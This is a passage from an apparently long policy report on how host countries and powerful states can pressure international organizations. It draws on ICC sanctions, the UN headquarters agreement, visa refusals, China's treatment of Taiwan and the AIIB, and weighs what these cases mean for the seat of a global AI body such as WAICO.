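A government can also wait until an official's term ends and back another candidate. Robert Watson, the American chair of the IPCC, lost his post this way in the same month as Bustani. ExxonMobil had asked the White House a year earlier whether it could have Watson replaced, and the administration backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer, who won the election by 76 votes to 49. Because Watson lost an election and was not dismissed, there was no decision for a tribunal to annul. Governments could use the same method against the UN's AI panel, since the General Assembly appoints all 40 members for three-year terms.

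China removed the president of Interpol in 2018 by arresting him. Meng Hongwei, a Chinese official, disappeared on a visit home that September, and Interpol received his resignation within two weeks. A Chinese court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery. China may have had purely domestic reasons for the arrest, and Interpol carried on because its secretary general ran the daily work. But the case shows that officials of international organizations remain within reach of their own governments whenever they or their families go home.

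### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States, China and Russia are not among its 125 members, so none of them can withhold dues from it or vote out its prosecutor. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2026), members had paid about 94 percent of the year's dues by April 30, and the court had no shortage of cash.

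The United States turned to sanctions because it was angry about the International Criminal Court's investigations in Afghanistan and the Palestinian territories and its 2024 arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. President Trump signed the order authorizing the sanctions on February 6, 2025.

| Date | Whom the United States listed | Running total of officials |
|---|---|---|
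| February 2025 | Prosecutor Karim Khan | 1 |
| June 2025 | Four judges | 5 |
| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors | 9 |
| December 2025 | Two judges | 11 |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a member of the prosecutor's staff | 13 |
| October 2026 | The court itself | 13 |

Nine of the International Criminal Court's eighteen judges are now on the sanctions list, according to Akane (2026). She had to send the General Assembly a recording of her address, *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*.

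The order forbids Americans to give a listed person money, goods or services. Violators risk twenty years in prison or a fine of $1 million. Banks in other countries often follow the rules too, because they need access to dollars. Newsday reported that Khan's bank accounts were closed. Judge Kimberly Prost of Canada immediately lost the use of her credit cards. Amazon's voice assistant also stopped responding to her at home in The Hague (The Irish Times' *‘It’s surreal’* (2025)).

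Khan also lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped its services to the ICC, according to the Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Both statements could be true if only Khan's account was disconnected. The incident alarmed the court because it relied on American companies for much more than email. In 2022, its prosecutors had signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose cloud software stores and sorts evidence. They kept other evidence with a Boston firm.

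In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German state company. The change covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You (2025). Osvaldo Zavala Giler, a senior court official, said the court had to reduce its dependence even if this was "expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term", as Brussels Signal (2025) reported. Moving years of evidence to another system is harder and takes longer than replacing office software, and a mistake could harm a trial.

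The sanctions on individuals slowed the court but did not stop it. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told Justice Info that the prosecutor's office worked more slowly in the first months because staff were unsure what the rules allowed. The court still sentenced a Sudanese militia commander to twenty years in December 2025, confirmed charges against the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte in April 2026, and convicted another defendant that September. Germany arrested a Libyan suspect and handed him over to the court.

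Sanctions on the whole institution are much more dangerous. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the US Treasury issued four licences alongside them. One lasts 180 days, until April 7, 2027, and allows the transactions the court needs to keep operating. The others cover information technology, pensions and detainees. The technology licence may reduce the harm, but the US government can withdraw it. Thorne expected sanctions of this kind to "bring things to a halt", and an anonymous source told Justice Info that they would affect the payment of staff, security and even catering. It won't be clear whether these predictions are right before the operating licence ends in April.

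The State Department said the 180 days would give the court's members time to make progress on American concerns. The United States wants the court to give up jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states and over sitting leaders. Lee (2026) reported in *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that the United States would finish off the court unless it stopped threatening Americans, and said he expected American allies to join in. These sanctions target the court directly, but they are also economic coercion because the United States wants to change what the court's members do.

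### How the Netherlands and the other members responded

The Dutch government first asked the court's suppliers not to do more than the sanctions required. After the October announcement, it pressed the EU to prepare its blocking statute, a 1996 law that can forbid European companies to obey listed foreign sanctions. Quell (2026) reports in *‘Piece by piece’* that Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen called this the "nuclear option".

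The statute has a poor record. The EU extended it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran from American sanctions, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. The statute might work better for the court, because it would need to protect only a few banks and suppliers rather than trade with a whole country. A Dutch bank with little American business could agree to serve the court, but European law can't make a company in the United States provide software.

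Some of the court's supporters think the Dutch have been too timid. *Berendsen says Netherlands will fight US sanctions against ICC* (Darroch, 2026) quotes an opposition politician who called the government's position "super weak", and reports a campaign group's claim that Dutch talks with Washington would erode the court's powers. Berendsen says he wants to reverse the sanctions, prevent new ones and protect the court's independence.

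On December 7, 2026, the members unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to eleven states, including the Netherlands, to seek an end to the sanctions. Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) reports that the group can't make decisions for the members and that the meeting did not adopt the American demands. The members have held firm so far, but with four months left they have not yet faced the full consequences. Judges have also closed part of the court's Afghanistan investigations that could have looked at American troops. They may have done so for legal reasons alone, but Washington wanted this result.

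Russia opposes the court just as strongly but has done it less practical damage. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced nine ICC officials in their absence to between three and a half and fifteen years in prison. They now have to avoid countries that might hand them over, but they can still use a bank, because Russia controls no payment network or software they need. Russia has also tried to break into the OPCW's computers. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military officers with hacking equipment in a car parked beside the organization, which was then dealing with the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England.

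China has not imposed sanctions of this kind on the court, but Reuters reports that Xi joined Trump and Vladimir Putin in November in calling for it to exempt sitting heads of state. If an AI body's inspectors troubled both frontier states, the body could not count on either one to defend it from the other.

### What an AI body would need from others

A centre that tests AI models can't work without computers, whereas a court can use paper files if it has to. The centre also depends on the companies and governments whose technology it would examine.

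| What the body would need | Who could cut it off | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States, through export licences; Taiwan and the Netherlands, through manufacturing | Use the chips it already owns |
| Rented cloud computing | Mainly the United States | Run smaller tests on its own machines |
| Closed models | The developer or its government, chiefly in the United States and China | Test models with published weights |
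| Experts with security clearance | The government that cleared them | Work from unclassified evidence |
| Entry to data centres | The state where they stand | Study satellite images, electricity use and chip sales |
| Banks and office software | Mainly the United States | Use other currencies and open-source software, at some cost |

Chips are the easiest of these to secure in advance. At the price in the MIRI draft, about $500,000 for 16 Nvidia H100s, a testing centre could buy 512 for $16 million. That excludes electricity and engineers and is nearly twice what the IPCC spends in a year, but a group of middle powers could afford it. The centre would need American export licences to buy the chips, and could then use them for several years without asking again. The IAEA is similarly protected because it analyses nuclear samples in its own laboratory outside Vienna.

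The body could not stockpile access to closed models in this way, because a developer that lets outsiders test a model usually keeps the weights and gives them an account, which it can cancel. The body could ask for a copy of the weights, but a company would be reluctant to give such a valuable secret to an organization with staff from rival states. If the body lost access, it would be left with models with published weights, which usually trail the best closed ones, and would know less about the systems that worry governments most.

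Governments could also deprive the body of experts. Few people know enough to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and many of them work for frontier companies or need a government's clearance to see the relevant evidence. Their governments could withdraw that clearance or tell them not to serve. Inspected states can also object to individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors from working in the country, as its agreement with the agency allowed. The agency continued its inspections, but with less expertise.

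Sanctions could also reach people who never work at a headquarters. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Francesca Albanese, an unpaid UN expert on the Palestinian territories, under the same order it used against the ICC. The UN's AI panel is made up of similar part-time experts. A professor who needs American research grants, conferences and cloud accounts could lose a lot if a report angers the US government, and might leave out a finding even if no one threatens them.

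The effect of a cut-off depends on what the organization does. A forum, a scientific panel or a standards committee could carry on even if the United States and China both withdrew their help. A centre that shares technology could keep distributing open models but not the newest chips. A testing centre would lose much of its value without access to closed models, and an inspectorate would lose nearly all of its value if a frontier state refused to admit its inspectors. WAICO could get computing power and models from China, which would protect it from an American cut-off but make it dependent on China.

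### When the strongest member leaves

UNESCO has repeatedly survived the loss of its strongest member. The United States, which had provided a quarter of the budget, left at the end of 1984 and did not return until 2003. It stopped paying in 2011, when UNESCO admitted Palestine as a member, and left again at the end of 2018. UNESCO had to cut programmes and staff, but in November 2021 its 193 members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI without the United States. American officials later said that the country's absence was letting China shape rules on AI and technology education, and the United States rejoined in 2023. It is due to leave for a third time on December 31, 2026. It now provides only about 8 percent of UNESCO's funding, so this departure should do less damage than the first.

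UNESCO could write a recommendation without the United States because the text required nothing of the US government. The Open Skies Treaty, which had a commission in Vienna but no large organization, depended on its strongest members giving each other access to their airspace. It let its 34 parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites, and they had made more than 1,500 flights by November 2020, when the United States left, accusing Russia of violations. Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but US allies could still fly over Russia. Russia asked those allies to promise in writing not to share their pictures with the United States, was not satisfied with their answers, and left in December 2021.

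The treaty's main purpose was to open Russia and the United States to inspection. It is still in force among the remaining parties, but it no longer opens either country. An AI inspectorate could break down in the same way. If the United States withdrew and its allies stayed, China would have good reason to fear that whatever inspectors learned in Chinese data centres would reach Washington, while China would have no chance of seeing inside American ones.

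## What power a host country has over an organization

Any government with enough economic weight can withhold money from an organization or sanction its staff, but only the host country controls the airport, the streets and the power supply. The host can therefore keep people out, watch and influence the people who work there, and withdraw services the organization needs. Headquarters agreements are meant to limit all three powers. The best-known one, which the United Nations and the United States signed in 1947, has a long enough history to show where such agreements fail.

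### How a headquarters agreement works

Under section 9 of the 1947 agreement, American police and officials may enter the UN's headquarters district in Manhattan only with the Secretary-General's consent. In return, the UN must not let the district become a refuge for people avoiding arrest. American law still applies inside, except where the agreement or the UN's own regulations replace it.

Most of the rules on staff and money come from a companion treaty, the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the United States joined only in 1970. Staff are immune from lawsuits and prosecution for what they do as part of their jobs, but they can still be prosecuted for other acts, such as robbing a bank. The most senior officials have the fuller immunity of diplomats, and the Secretary-General can waive the immunity of any other official. The UN pays no direct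 taxes, and its staff generally pay no income tax on their salaries. The United States does tax its own citizens who work for the UN, and the UN refunds them. The UN can also send messages in code and by courier, and the host may not censor them.

In Section 17 of the 1947 agreement, the American government promises to do what it can to keep the UN's water, electricity, telephones and other public services running and, if they are interrupted, to give the UN the same priority as its own essential agencies.

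The rules on entry have caused the most trouble. Section 11, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times' *1947 Accord Between U.S., U.N* (1988), forbids federal, state and local authorities to impede the travel of members' representatives, UN officials and several other groups to or from the headquarters. Section 12 applies this rule even when the United States is on bad terms with the visitor's government. Section 13 requires any visas these visitors need to be free and issued as promptly as possible. Congress has acknowledged part of this duty in the U.S. Code. *United States responsibilities for employees of the United Nations* records that the country has accepted an obligation "to permit and to facilitate" the entry of people whom the UN employs or authorizes to do its official business.

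Under section 21, three arbitrators make the final decision in any dispute between the two sides about the agreement. The Secretary-General names one, the US Secretary of State names another, and those two choose the third. If they can't agree, the president of the International Court of Justice appoints the third. But section 21 provides no remedy if the host refuses to name its arbitrator.

The other weak point is national security. When Congress approved the agreement in 1947, it added that nothing in the agreement diminished the country's right to protect its own security and to control the entry of foreigners into any area beyond the headquarters district and its immediate vicinity. American governments have read this as permission to refuse a visa on security grounds. The UN has never agreed, and no tribunal has settled the question. In papers from the archive of Dag Hammarskjöld, then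 Secretary-General, the United Nations (1953) accepted that some visitors might have visas valid only for the district and its surroundings, but not that the United States could keep them from the headquarters altogether. It reasoned that a host with that power could use the same argument to revoke any other right in the agreement.

### The Palestinian mission and Arafat's visa

The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had been a UN observer, with an office in New York, since 1974. In December 1987 Congress passed a law that made it illegal for the PLO to keep an office anywhere in the United States. The Reagan administration had opposed the measure, and the Secretary of State had said that closing the office would violate the headquarters agreement. Reagan signed the law anyway because it was part of a larger bill that funded the State Department.

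In January 1988 the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, invoked section 21, and in February the UN named its arbitrator. The United States did not name one, arguing at first that no dispute existed because it had not yet applied the law. In March the Attorney General decided that the law required him to close the office regardless of the agreement, and he sued the mission in a New York court. American diplomats then told the UN that arbitration would serve no useful purpose while that case was pending.

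The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the United States had to arbitrate. On April 26, in *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21*, the judges unanimously answered that it did. They found that a dispute existed as soon as the two sides held opposing views about their obligations, and that the UN did not have to wait for an American court, since section 21 was meant to settle such disputes without one. The judges did not decide whether closing the mission would break the agreement, because the Assembly had not asked.

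The opinion was advisory, and the arbitration never took place. An American judge, Edmund Palmieri, saved the UN mission in June 1988 by ruling that the law did not apply to it, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to override the headquarters agreement. The administration did not appeal. The agreement therefore protected the Palestinians only because an independent court in the host country was willing to rule against its own government. If Congress had written a clearer law, Palmieri would probably have had to let the government close the office.

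That November the PLO's chairman, Yasser Arafat, applied for a visa to address the General Assembly. Secretary of State George Shultz refused it, saying that Arafat knew of and supported terrorism against Americans. The Assembly voted 151 to 2 to ask Shultz to reconsider. When he would not, it voted to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on December 13. The next day, after Arafat had renounced terrorism at a press conference, the United States agreed to open talks with the PLO.

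The move worked because the UN already had a suitable building in Switzerland and the Swiss were willing to admit Arafat. But the Assembly met there for only three days, on one subject, and did the rest of its work in New York. The refusal did the United States little harm beyond some embarrassment.

### Visa refusals since then

The United States has used the same power many times since. In 2014 it refused a visa to Hamid Aboutalebi, Iran's choice for UN ambassador, because of his links to the students who took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in 1979. Iran eventually sent someone else. In 2019 several members of Russia's delegation did not get visas in time for the General Assembly. That December the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to consider arbitration if such problems continued beyond "a reasonable and finite period of time".

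On August 29, 2025, the State Department announced that it was denying and revoking the visas of Palestinian officials before the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. The decision affected President Mahmoud Abbas and about 80 others, but not the staff of the Palestinian mission in New York. The department's reasons included Palestinian appeals to the International Criminal Court and the World Court, so the United States was using its position as the UN's host to penalize Palestinian conduct at two other institutions.

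The UN asked Washington to reconsider but did not start arbitration. On September 19 the Assembly voted 145 to 5, with 6 abstentions, to let Abbas speak by video, and he spoke six days later. Some governments and campaigners had called for the Assembly to move to Geneva, as it did in 1988. That would have been much harder this time because Abbas was due to speak in the week when more than a hundred leaders come to New York, and the Assembly had less than a month to find another venue.

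People whom a host country excludes from a meeting now usually take part by video, as the president of the International Criminal Court did. A speech is nearly as effective by video, but delegates do much of their bargaining in corridors and over meals, where an absent delegation can't join in. Video also makes it easier for the host to exclude people, because the other members have less reason to move the meeting if the speech can go ahead anyway.

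The host can also restrict people it lets in. In September 2025 the United States gave Brazil's health minister a visa that confined him to a few blocks of Manhattan, and he stayed at home. The United States also revoked the visa of Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, after he addressed a street protest in New York and urged American soldiers to disobey Trump. Petro had already spoken to the Assembly. His case is harder to judge than Abbas's, because the agreement protects official business at the UN and he spoke at the protest outside the UN.

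### Watching and influencing the staff

A headquarters agreement is weaker against surveillance, because the organization may never find out about it. In August 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken the encryption of the UN's video conferences in New York. The inviolability of the UN's premises ought to rule this out, but the UN had no practical way to check whether it was being monitored. It asked the American government, which gave an assurance that it was not monitoring the UN's communications and would not do so in future, but did not say whether it had done so in the past.

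Outsiders can also spy on an organization. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky found spying software in hotels that had been venues for the nuclear talks with Iran. Swiss prosecutors investigated a suspected case in Geneva but could not identify the culprits. A host has advantages over outside spies, though, because it can work through local telephone companies, landlords and cleaners, and has years to do so.

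A host country can also put pressure on staff who are its own citizens. In 1953, FBI agents working inside the UN building fingerprinted American employees and questioned them about their loyalty. This didn't break the rule on inviolable premises, because Hammarskjöld's predecessor, Trygve Lie, had let the agents in. Lie had also dismissed Americans who refused to tell a Senate committee whether they had been communists. Hammarskjöld ordered the agents out that November. The legal protection was the same under both men, but its effect depended on whether the Secretary-General was willing to use it.

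In June 2023 Bob Pickard, the Canadian head of communications at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing, resigned and left China. He said that Communist Party members dominated the bank and operated inside it like a secret police. Canada suspended its activity at the bank. The bank denied his claims, and its internal review found no evidence for them. Neither the bank's own review nor one former employee's account is good evidence of whether the party controls the bank. Outsiders would have similar trouble judging WAICO's independence, especially if most of its junior staff come from Shanghai.

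### Cutting off services

Withdrawing services is the crudest of the three powers, and governments rarely use it against an organization they host willingly. The clearest recent case involves UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, which had a compound in East Jerusalem. Israel controls the area but is not an ordinary host, because most states consider it occupied territory. In December 2025 Israel's parliament voted to cut off water and electricity to the agency's buildings, and in January 2026 Israeli crews began demolishing structures in the compound. Israel accuses the agency of employing Hamas members and said the site no longer had immunity. Three months before the demolition began, the World Court had said that Israel must respect the agency's immunities.

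Private companies can also withdraw services without an order from the host. In 2010 JPMorgan Chase told diplomatic missions in New York that it would close their accounts, because checking them for money laundering cost more than the accounts earned. Some missions struggled to find another bank. The headquarters agreement obliges the American government to help with public services, but it doesn't require a bank or a cloud company to accept a customer.

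| Power | What the law offers | Where it fails | How far the law limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To exclude people | Duties on travel and visas, arbitration | The host claims a security exception and can refuse to arbitrate | Moderately for resident missions, weakly for visitors the host strongly opposes |
| To watch and influence | Inviolable premises and files, independence of staff | Spying is secret, and staff may fear for their careers or families | Weakly |
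| To withdraw services | Duty to help maintain water, power and telephones | Banks and technology companies can refuse to serve | Strongly for utilities in a willing host, hardly at all for banking and computing |

These ratings are for a host with independent courts and an agreement that everyone can read.

### What is known about WAICO's terms in Shanghai

WAICO's legal protections are not yet clear. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs does not mention immunities, visas or disputes with the host in its account of the founding agreement, and China's ratification decision is a single sentence approving the agreement. These terms could appear in the founding agreement, a separate headquarters agreement with China, or both.

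The wording matters a great deal, because Chinese regulations from 1986 leave the immunities of international organizations to China's treaties and agreements. The UN's 1946 convention covers only the UN itself, so WAICO can't rely on it. China does have precedents for a proper agreement, having signed headquarters agreements in 2016 with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) and the New Development Bank, which is also in Shanghai. The AIIB's founding articles also protect its files and exempt its foreign staff from immigration restrictions. China would have no obvious reason to offer WAICO less than it gave the banks.

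Even good terms would be harder to enforce in Shanghai than in New York. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, and in 2017 the country's chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence as a false Western idea. A ruling like Palmieri's against the government is very unlikely, so an organization in Shanghai would depend more on outside arbitration. Delegates also need a right to leave. In 2025 China stopped a US Commerce Department employee from going home after a private visit. Diplomatic immunity should prevent this for official delegates, but a visiting engineer or academic might not have it.

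WAICO's voting rule limits China's influence more clearly. According to Magliveras, Article 7 requires two-thirds of the members to be present and to seek consensus first. If every effort to reach consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. China has no formal veto, and if all 38 signatories were members and voted, it would need twelve others to help it block a decision. Members also elect the chair and must take account of geographical balance when they do. However, these rules protect only members whose delegates can attend, and the host controls who enters the country.

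China chose Shanghai to host WAICO partly for the city's AI industry. Officials told China Daily in 2025 that they hoped to use China's AI strengths, particularly Shanghai's, to promote cooperation. But if WAICO relied on those strengths, China could withdraw more services than the United States can in New York. SESEC reported in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, so members may have time to ask for safeguards.

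### How China treats Taiwan

Taiwan is the hardest test of China as a host, because China claims the island as its territory. It is also the most relevant test for AI, because of its chip industry. China and Taiwan both belong to APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, which Taiwan joined in 1991 as "Chinese Taipei". China has hosted APEC's annual summit three times.

When Shanghai hosted the leaders' meeting in 2001, China rejected Taiwan's choice of envoy, a former vice-president, and Taiwan did not attend. In 2014, when relations between the two were good, another former vice-president attended the Beijing summit and met Xi.

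Relations between China and Taiwan were very poor before the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. China refuses to talk to Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, and since 2024 its legal guidelines have allowed the death penalty for supporters of Taiwanese independence in extreme cases. Taiwan's government assessed the risks before it let any official travel (*MAC approves China travel for APEC*, Taipei Times, 2026). In September, Taiwan's labour minister went to an APEC event in China, the first visit by a minister under Lai (*Taiwan minister makes rare trip to China for APEC event*, AsiaOne, 2026).

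The two sides then argued over Taiwan's invitation to the summit, which Taiwan said had come by email instead of by letter. A Chinese spokeswoman replied that Taiwan could attend if it respected the one-China principle, an APEC memorandum and established practice (Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026)). Taiwan also asked for a written guarantee of equal treatment (AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026)).

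Stan Shih, the founder of the computer company Acer, went as Taiwan's envoy to APEC and returned safely. Members of his delegation said that Taiwan and China had held 17 rounds of talks over APEC and that China had blocked ministers from attending. They called the treatment an exception that set no precedent (SETN's *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例* (2026)). A Taiwanese official complained of several other cases of improper treatment during the meetings (webindia123's *Taiwan flags improper treatment by China during APEC meetings* (2026)).

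In 2026 China used its position as host to lower Taiwan's status but did not exclude it, even though the two governments were barely speaking. Taiwan was already a full member, and keeping it out would have annoyed the other members at a summit that Xi wanted to go well. Taiwan could not rely on existing membership in WAICO, which is open to sovereign states, because China doesn't regard Taiwan as one.

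The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is probably a better guide. Taiwan asked to be a founding member in 2015, and China turned it down. The bank's rules require a non-sovereign applicant to apply through the member responsible for its foreign relations. The bank's president said in 2016 that Taiwan would have to apply through China's finance ministry, and Taiwan gave up.

But China can keep Taiwan out of an organization it does not host. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly in Geneva as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but has not been invited since, because China objects and most members accept its position. Moving WAICO to Switzerland would make a visit safer for a Taiwanese chip engineer without making Taiwan a member.

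### When someone coerces the host

A host can come under pressure too. The Netherlands has faced it over the International Criminal Court, and Switzerland, home of the UN's European headquarters, is economically exposed. On August 7, 2025, the United States began charging a tariff of 39 percent on most Swiss goods, compared with 15 percent on the European Union's. Medicines, the largest Swiss export to the United States, were exempt, but the Swiss economy still shrank by about half a percent in the third quarter.

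On November 14 the two governments announced a framework that cut the rate to 15 percent. Swiss companies were to invest $200 billion in the United States by the end of 2028, and Switzerland would lower its duties on American industrial goods and some food. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorize tariffs. Trump replaced them with a worldwide tariff of 10 percent under a law that allows it for only 150 days unless Congress extends it. In March his administration opened an investigation that could justify new tariffs on Switzerland and fifteen other economies. The 39 percent rate has therefore lost its legal basis, but Switzerland remains exposed to tariffs under other laws.

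There is no good evidence that any of this changed how Switzerland treats the organizations it hosts. Trump complained about the American trade deficit, and the published terms of the framework cover trade and investment and do not mention Geneva. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI opened there in July 2026, although the United States dislikes UN governance of AI. However, a host can give in to pressure quietly, by processing a visa slowly or not offering a venue, and outsiders would rarely notice.

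People can also easily mistake a host country's decision for a response to economic pressure. In March 2025 Switzerland cancelled a conference on how the Geneva Conventions apply in the Palestinian territories because the governments it had invited disagreed too deeply. If it had cancelled the conference in September, many people would have blamed the tariff.

Belgium, which hosts NATO, offers much clearer evidence that such pressure can work. A 1993 law let Belgian courts try war crimes committed anywhere, and by 2003 people had filed complaints against several American leaders over Iraq. That June the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said in Brussels that American officials might stop attending meetings there, and that the United States would oppose spending on a new NATO headquarters until the matter was settled. Belgium repealed the law within two months. It had already narrowed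 the law that April, and many Belgian politicians were unhappy with it, so Rumsfeld faced weak resistance. But he threatened Belgium with the loss of the organization, a risk particular to hosts. The United States could make the same threat to Switzerland without imposing any tariff.

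## Whether the seat changes who takes part and who accepts the body

Because of the seat's location, a government might refuse to join a global AI body, it might join but find it too hard to send people, or its citizens might not accept the body's right to make rules. The evidence is strongest on whether governments can send people and weakest on whether citizens accept the body.

### Joining a bank in Beijing

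The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is the best test of whether a seat in China keeps states away. The Obama administration urged its allies to stay out, saying the bank might have low lending standards. In March 2015 Britain said it would join anyway. Germany, France and Italy followed within a week, and South Korea and Australia, which had hesitated for months, soon did the same. The bank had 57 prospective members that spring, and Dawn's *China to have veto power in AIIB* named the United States and Japan as the notable absentees.

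American allies were willing to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing against American advice. But membership offered them a stake in a new lender and a chance at construction contracts, and the United States did not threaten their trade, though it later did so over shipping emissions.

China provided 30.34 percent of the AIIB's capital. India came next with 8.52 percent, and Germany had 4.57 percent. China's capital gave it 26.06 percent of the votes, enough to block major decisions alone because they need 75 percent, according to GTR's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel*. The bank's first president, Jin Liqun, said in January 2016 that China would gradually lose this veto as more countries joined (Beijing Review's *AIIB Chief Rules Out China Veto Power* (2016)).

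That hasn't happened. The bank had 110 members by 2025, but Devex's *AIIB turns 10* still puts China's share at 26.6 percent. Devex calls this a shareholding, though it is much closer to China's share of the votes. The 75 percent rule is also still in use. AIIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) show that the directors applied it to a change in financial policy in December 2025.

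China kept its veto because most of the newcomers bought small stakes. If China bought no more shares, total votes would have to grow by more than 6 percent to push its share below the quarter it needs for a veto. A Japanese stake as large as India's would probably have been enough. By staying out, Japan and the United States helped China keep the veto, the power that critics of the bank most disliked.

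The bank has approved 326 projects worth more than $60 billion, by Devex's count, and has announced its first corporate loan in Latin America (AIIB (2026)). Canada joined late and suspended its activity in 2023, but its membership law, Government of Canada's *An Act to provide for the membership of Canada* (2017), was still in force in June 2026. Zou Jiayi became the bank's president in January, the second Chinese national to hold the post. China can block a major decision but needs many other members to pass one. Fair Observer's *China’s Grip Tightens on the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2026), an opinion article on the appointment, therefore goes too far in arguing that foreign members have only symbolic influence.

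WAICO has the same host country and founder, yet no G7 or EU state has been reported as a member, so the host country alone can't explain who joins. WAICO has no shares or construction contracts to offer rich countries, which also have their own AI forums. Relations between China and the West are much worse than in 2015, and governments that accepted a Chinese host then might refuse one now.

### How the renewable energy agency went to Abu Dhabi

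The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) shows how much many governments value a seat outside the West. Germany led the agency's creation and offered to host it in Bonn, while Austria offered Vienna and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) offered Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi was chosen even though the UAE had one of the highest carbon footprints per person in the world (DW, *UAE on top*, 2009).

The agency's members were due to vote on June 29, 2009, in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. Ministers from the UAE had visited 90 countries in two months and offered the agency rent-free offices. They expected between 92 and 101 of the 136 members to support the UAE's bid (The National's *UAE to house Irena headquarters*).

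The vote never took place. Shortly before it was due, Germany and Austria withdrew in exchange for an innovation centre in Bonn and a liaison office in Vienna. The US Embassy in Cairo's cable *U.S. Brokers IRENA Headquarters Agreement* (2009) credits the American delegation with the deal. A German spokesman told The National that Germany had proposed it first, to avoid a split between rich and poor countries, and both accounts could be true. Germany offered up to €4 million to set up its centre and €2–3 million a year to run it. The UAE insisted that both offices answer to the secretariat in Abu Dhabi, and that Germany and Austria pay for them on top of their normal dues.

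Germany stayed in IRENA after losing the headquarters. The United States signed the founding statute at the meeting where Germany lost, but in January 2026 it put IRENA and several other climate and energy bodies on its list of 66 organizations to leave. IRENA was still in the city that American diplomats had helped to choose, so its subject evidently mattered more to the United States than its location.

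The reasons so many poorer countries supported Abu Dhabi are less clear. Some wanted a headquarters outside the rich West. Others may have been thinking of the UAE's money, and Abu Dhabi's development fund later set aside $350 million in cheap loans for projects the agency recommended.

### Who can send a delegate

Practically every UN member has a permanent mission in New York, including Nauru, which has about 12,000 people. According to the *Liste des Etats représentés en Suisse* (Swiss Mission to the UN in Geneva, 2025), 183 of the 193 members had one in Geneva in April 2025, including 42 of the 45 states classed there as least developed. That was up from 152 of 191 members in 2004 (Canton of Geneva, 2004). Some of the members without a Geneva mission follow Geneva from another city, as Benin does from Paris.

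Far fewer states have an office in Nairobi, where the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) is based. The table compares the two cities for the first 48 UN members in alphabetical order, from Afghanistan to Denmark, using the Swiss list and UNEP's *Member States directory*.

| States with an office in the city | Geneva | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| First 48 UN members | At least 45 | 27 |
| The 11 least developed countries among them | 10 | 6 |

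One of the six in Nairobi, the Comoros, is represented by an honorary consul. Another 11 of the 48 deal with UNEP from elsewhere, four of them from Geneva, and ten have no accredited representative. UNEP lets governments accredit officials who work in their capitals or at other missions, so a state can take part without an office in Kenya. But these officials must fly in for meetings or miss the informal talks around them.

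The gap probably has more to do with how many organizations each city hosts than with the cities themselves. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Geneva ecosystem* (2026) counts about 40 with offices in Geneva. A poor country that already pays for a mission there can send the same diplomat to one more meeting at almost no extra cost, though that diplomat may already have too many meetings to attend. If an AI body were in a city with few other organizations, the country would have to open a new office there or pay for a flight to each meeting.

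Geneva is still expensive. At a Chatham House discussion of the city's future, the Swiss diplomat Alberto Groff admitted that it would never be as cheap as Addis Ababa. He argued that the companies and campaign groups around the UN there made the city worth the cost. This argument is more convincing for a government that can afford several diplomats than for one that can afford only one.

Visas are also a bigger obstacle for some nationalities than for others. In 2024 the Schengen countries, which include Switzerland, refused almost half of the short-stay visa applications from Nigeria, compared with about 15 percent worldwide. Official delegates have legal protections that ordinary applicants lack, so these figures overstate the problem for governments. The figures are more relevant to the researchers and campaigners whom a body such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI also invites. In 2018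 dozens of African AI researchers could not get Canadian visas in time for a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in Montreal. The organizers of another AI conference, ICLR, chose Addis Ababa for 2020, partly so that more Africans could attend, but the pandemic forced them to hold it online.

An organization can reduce these costs by meeting less often. The AIIB's directors live in their own countries and fly in or join by video, so a small member does not need to keep anyone in Beijing. But directors who live elsewhere find it harder to supervise the staff, and Devex reports doubts about whether the bank spends enough on accountability.

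### Who gets the jobs

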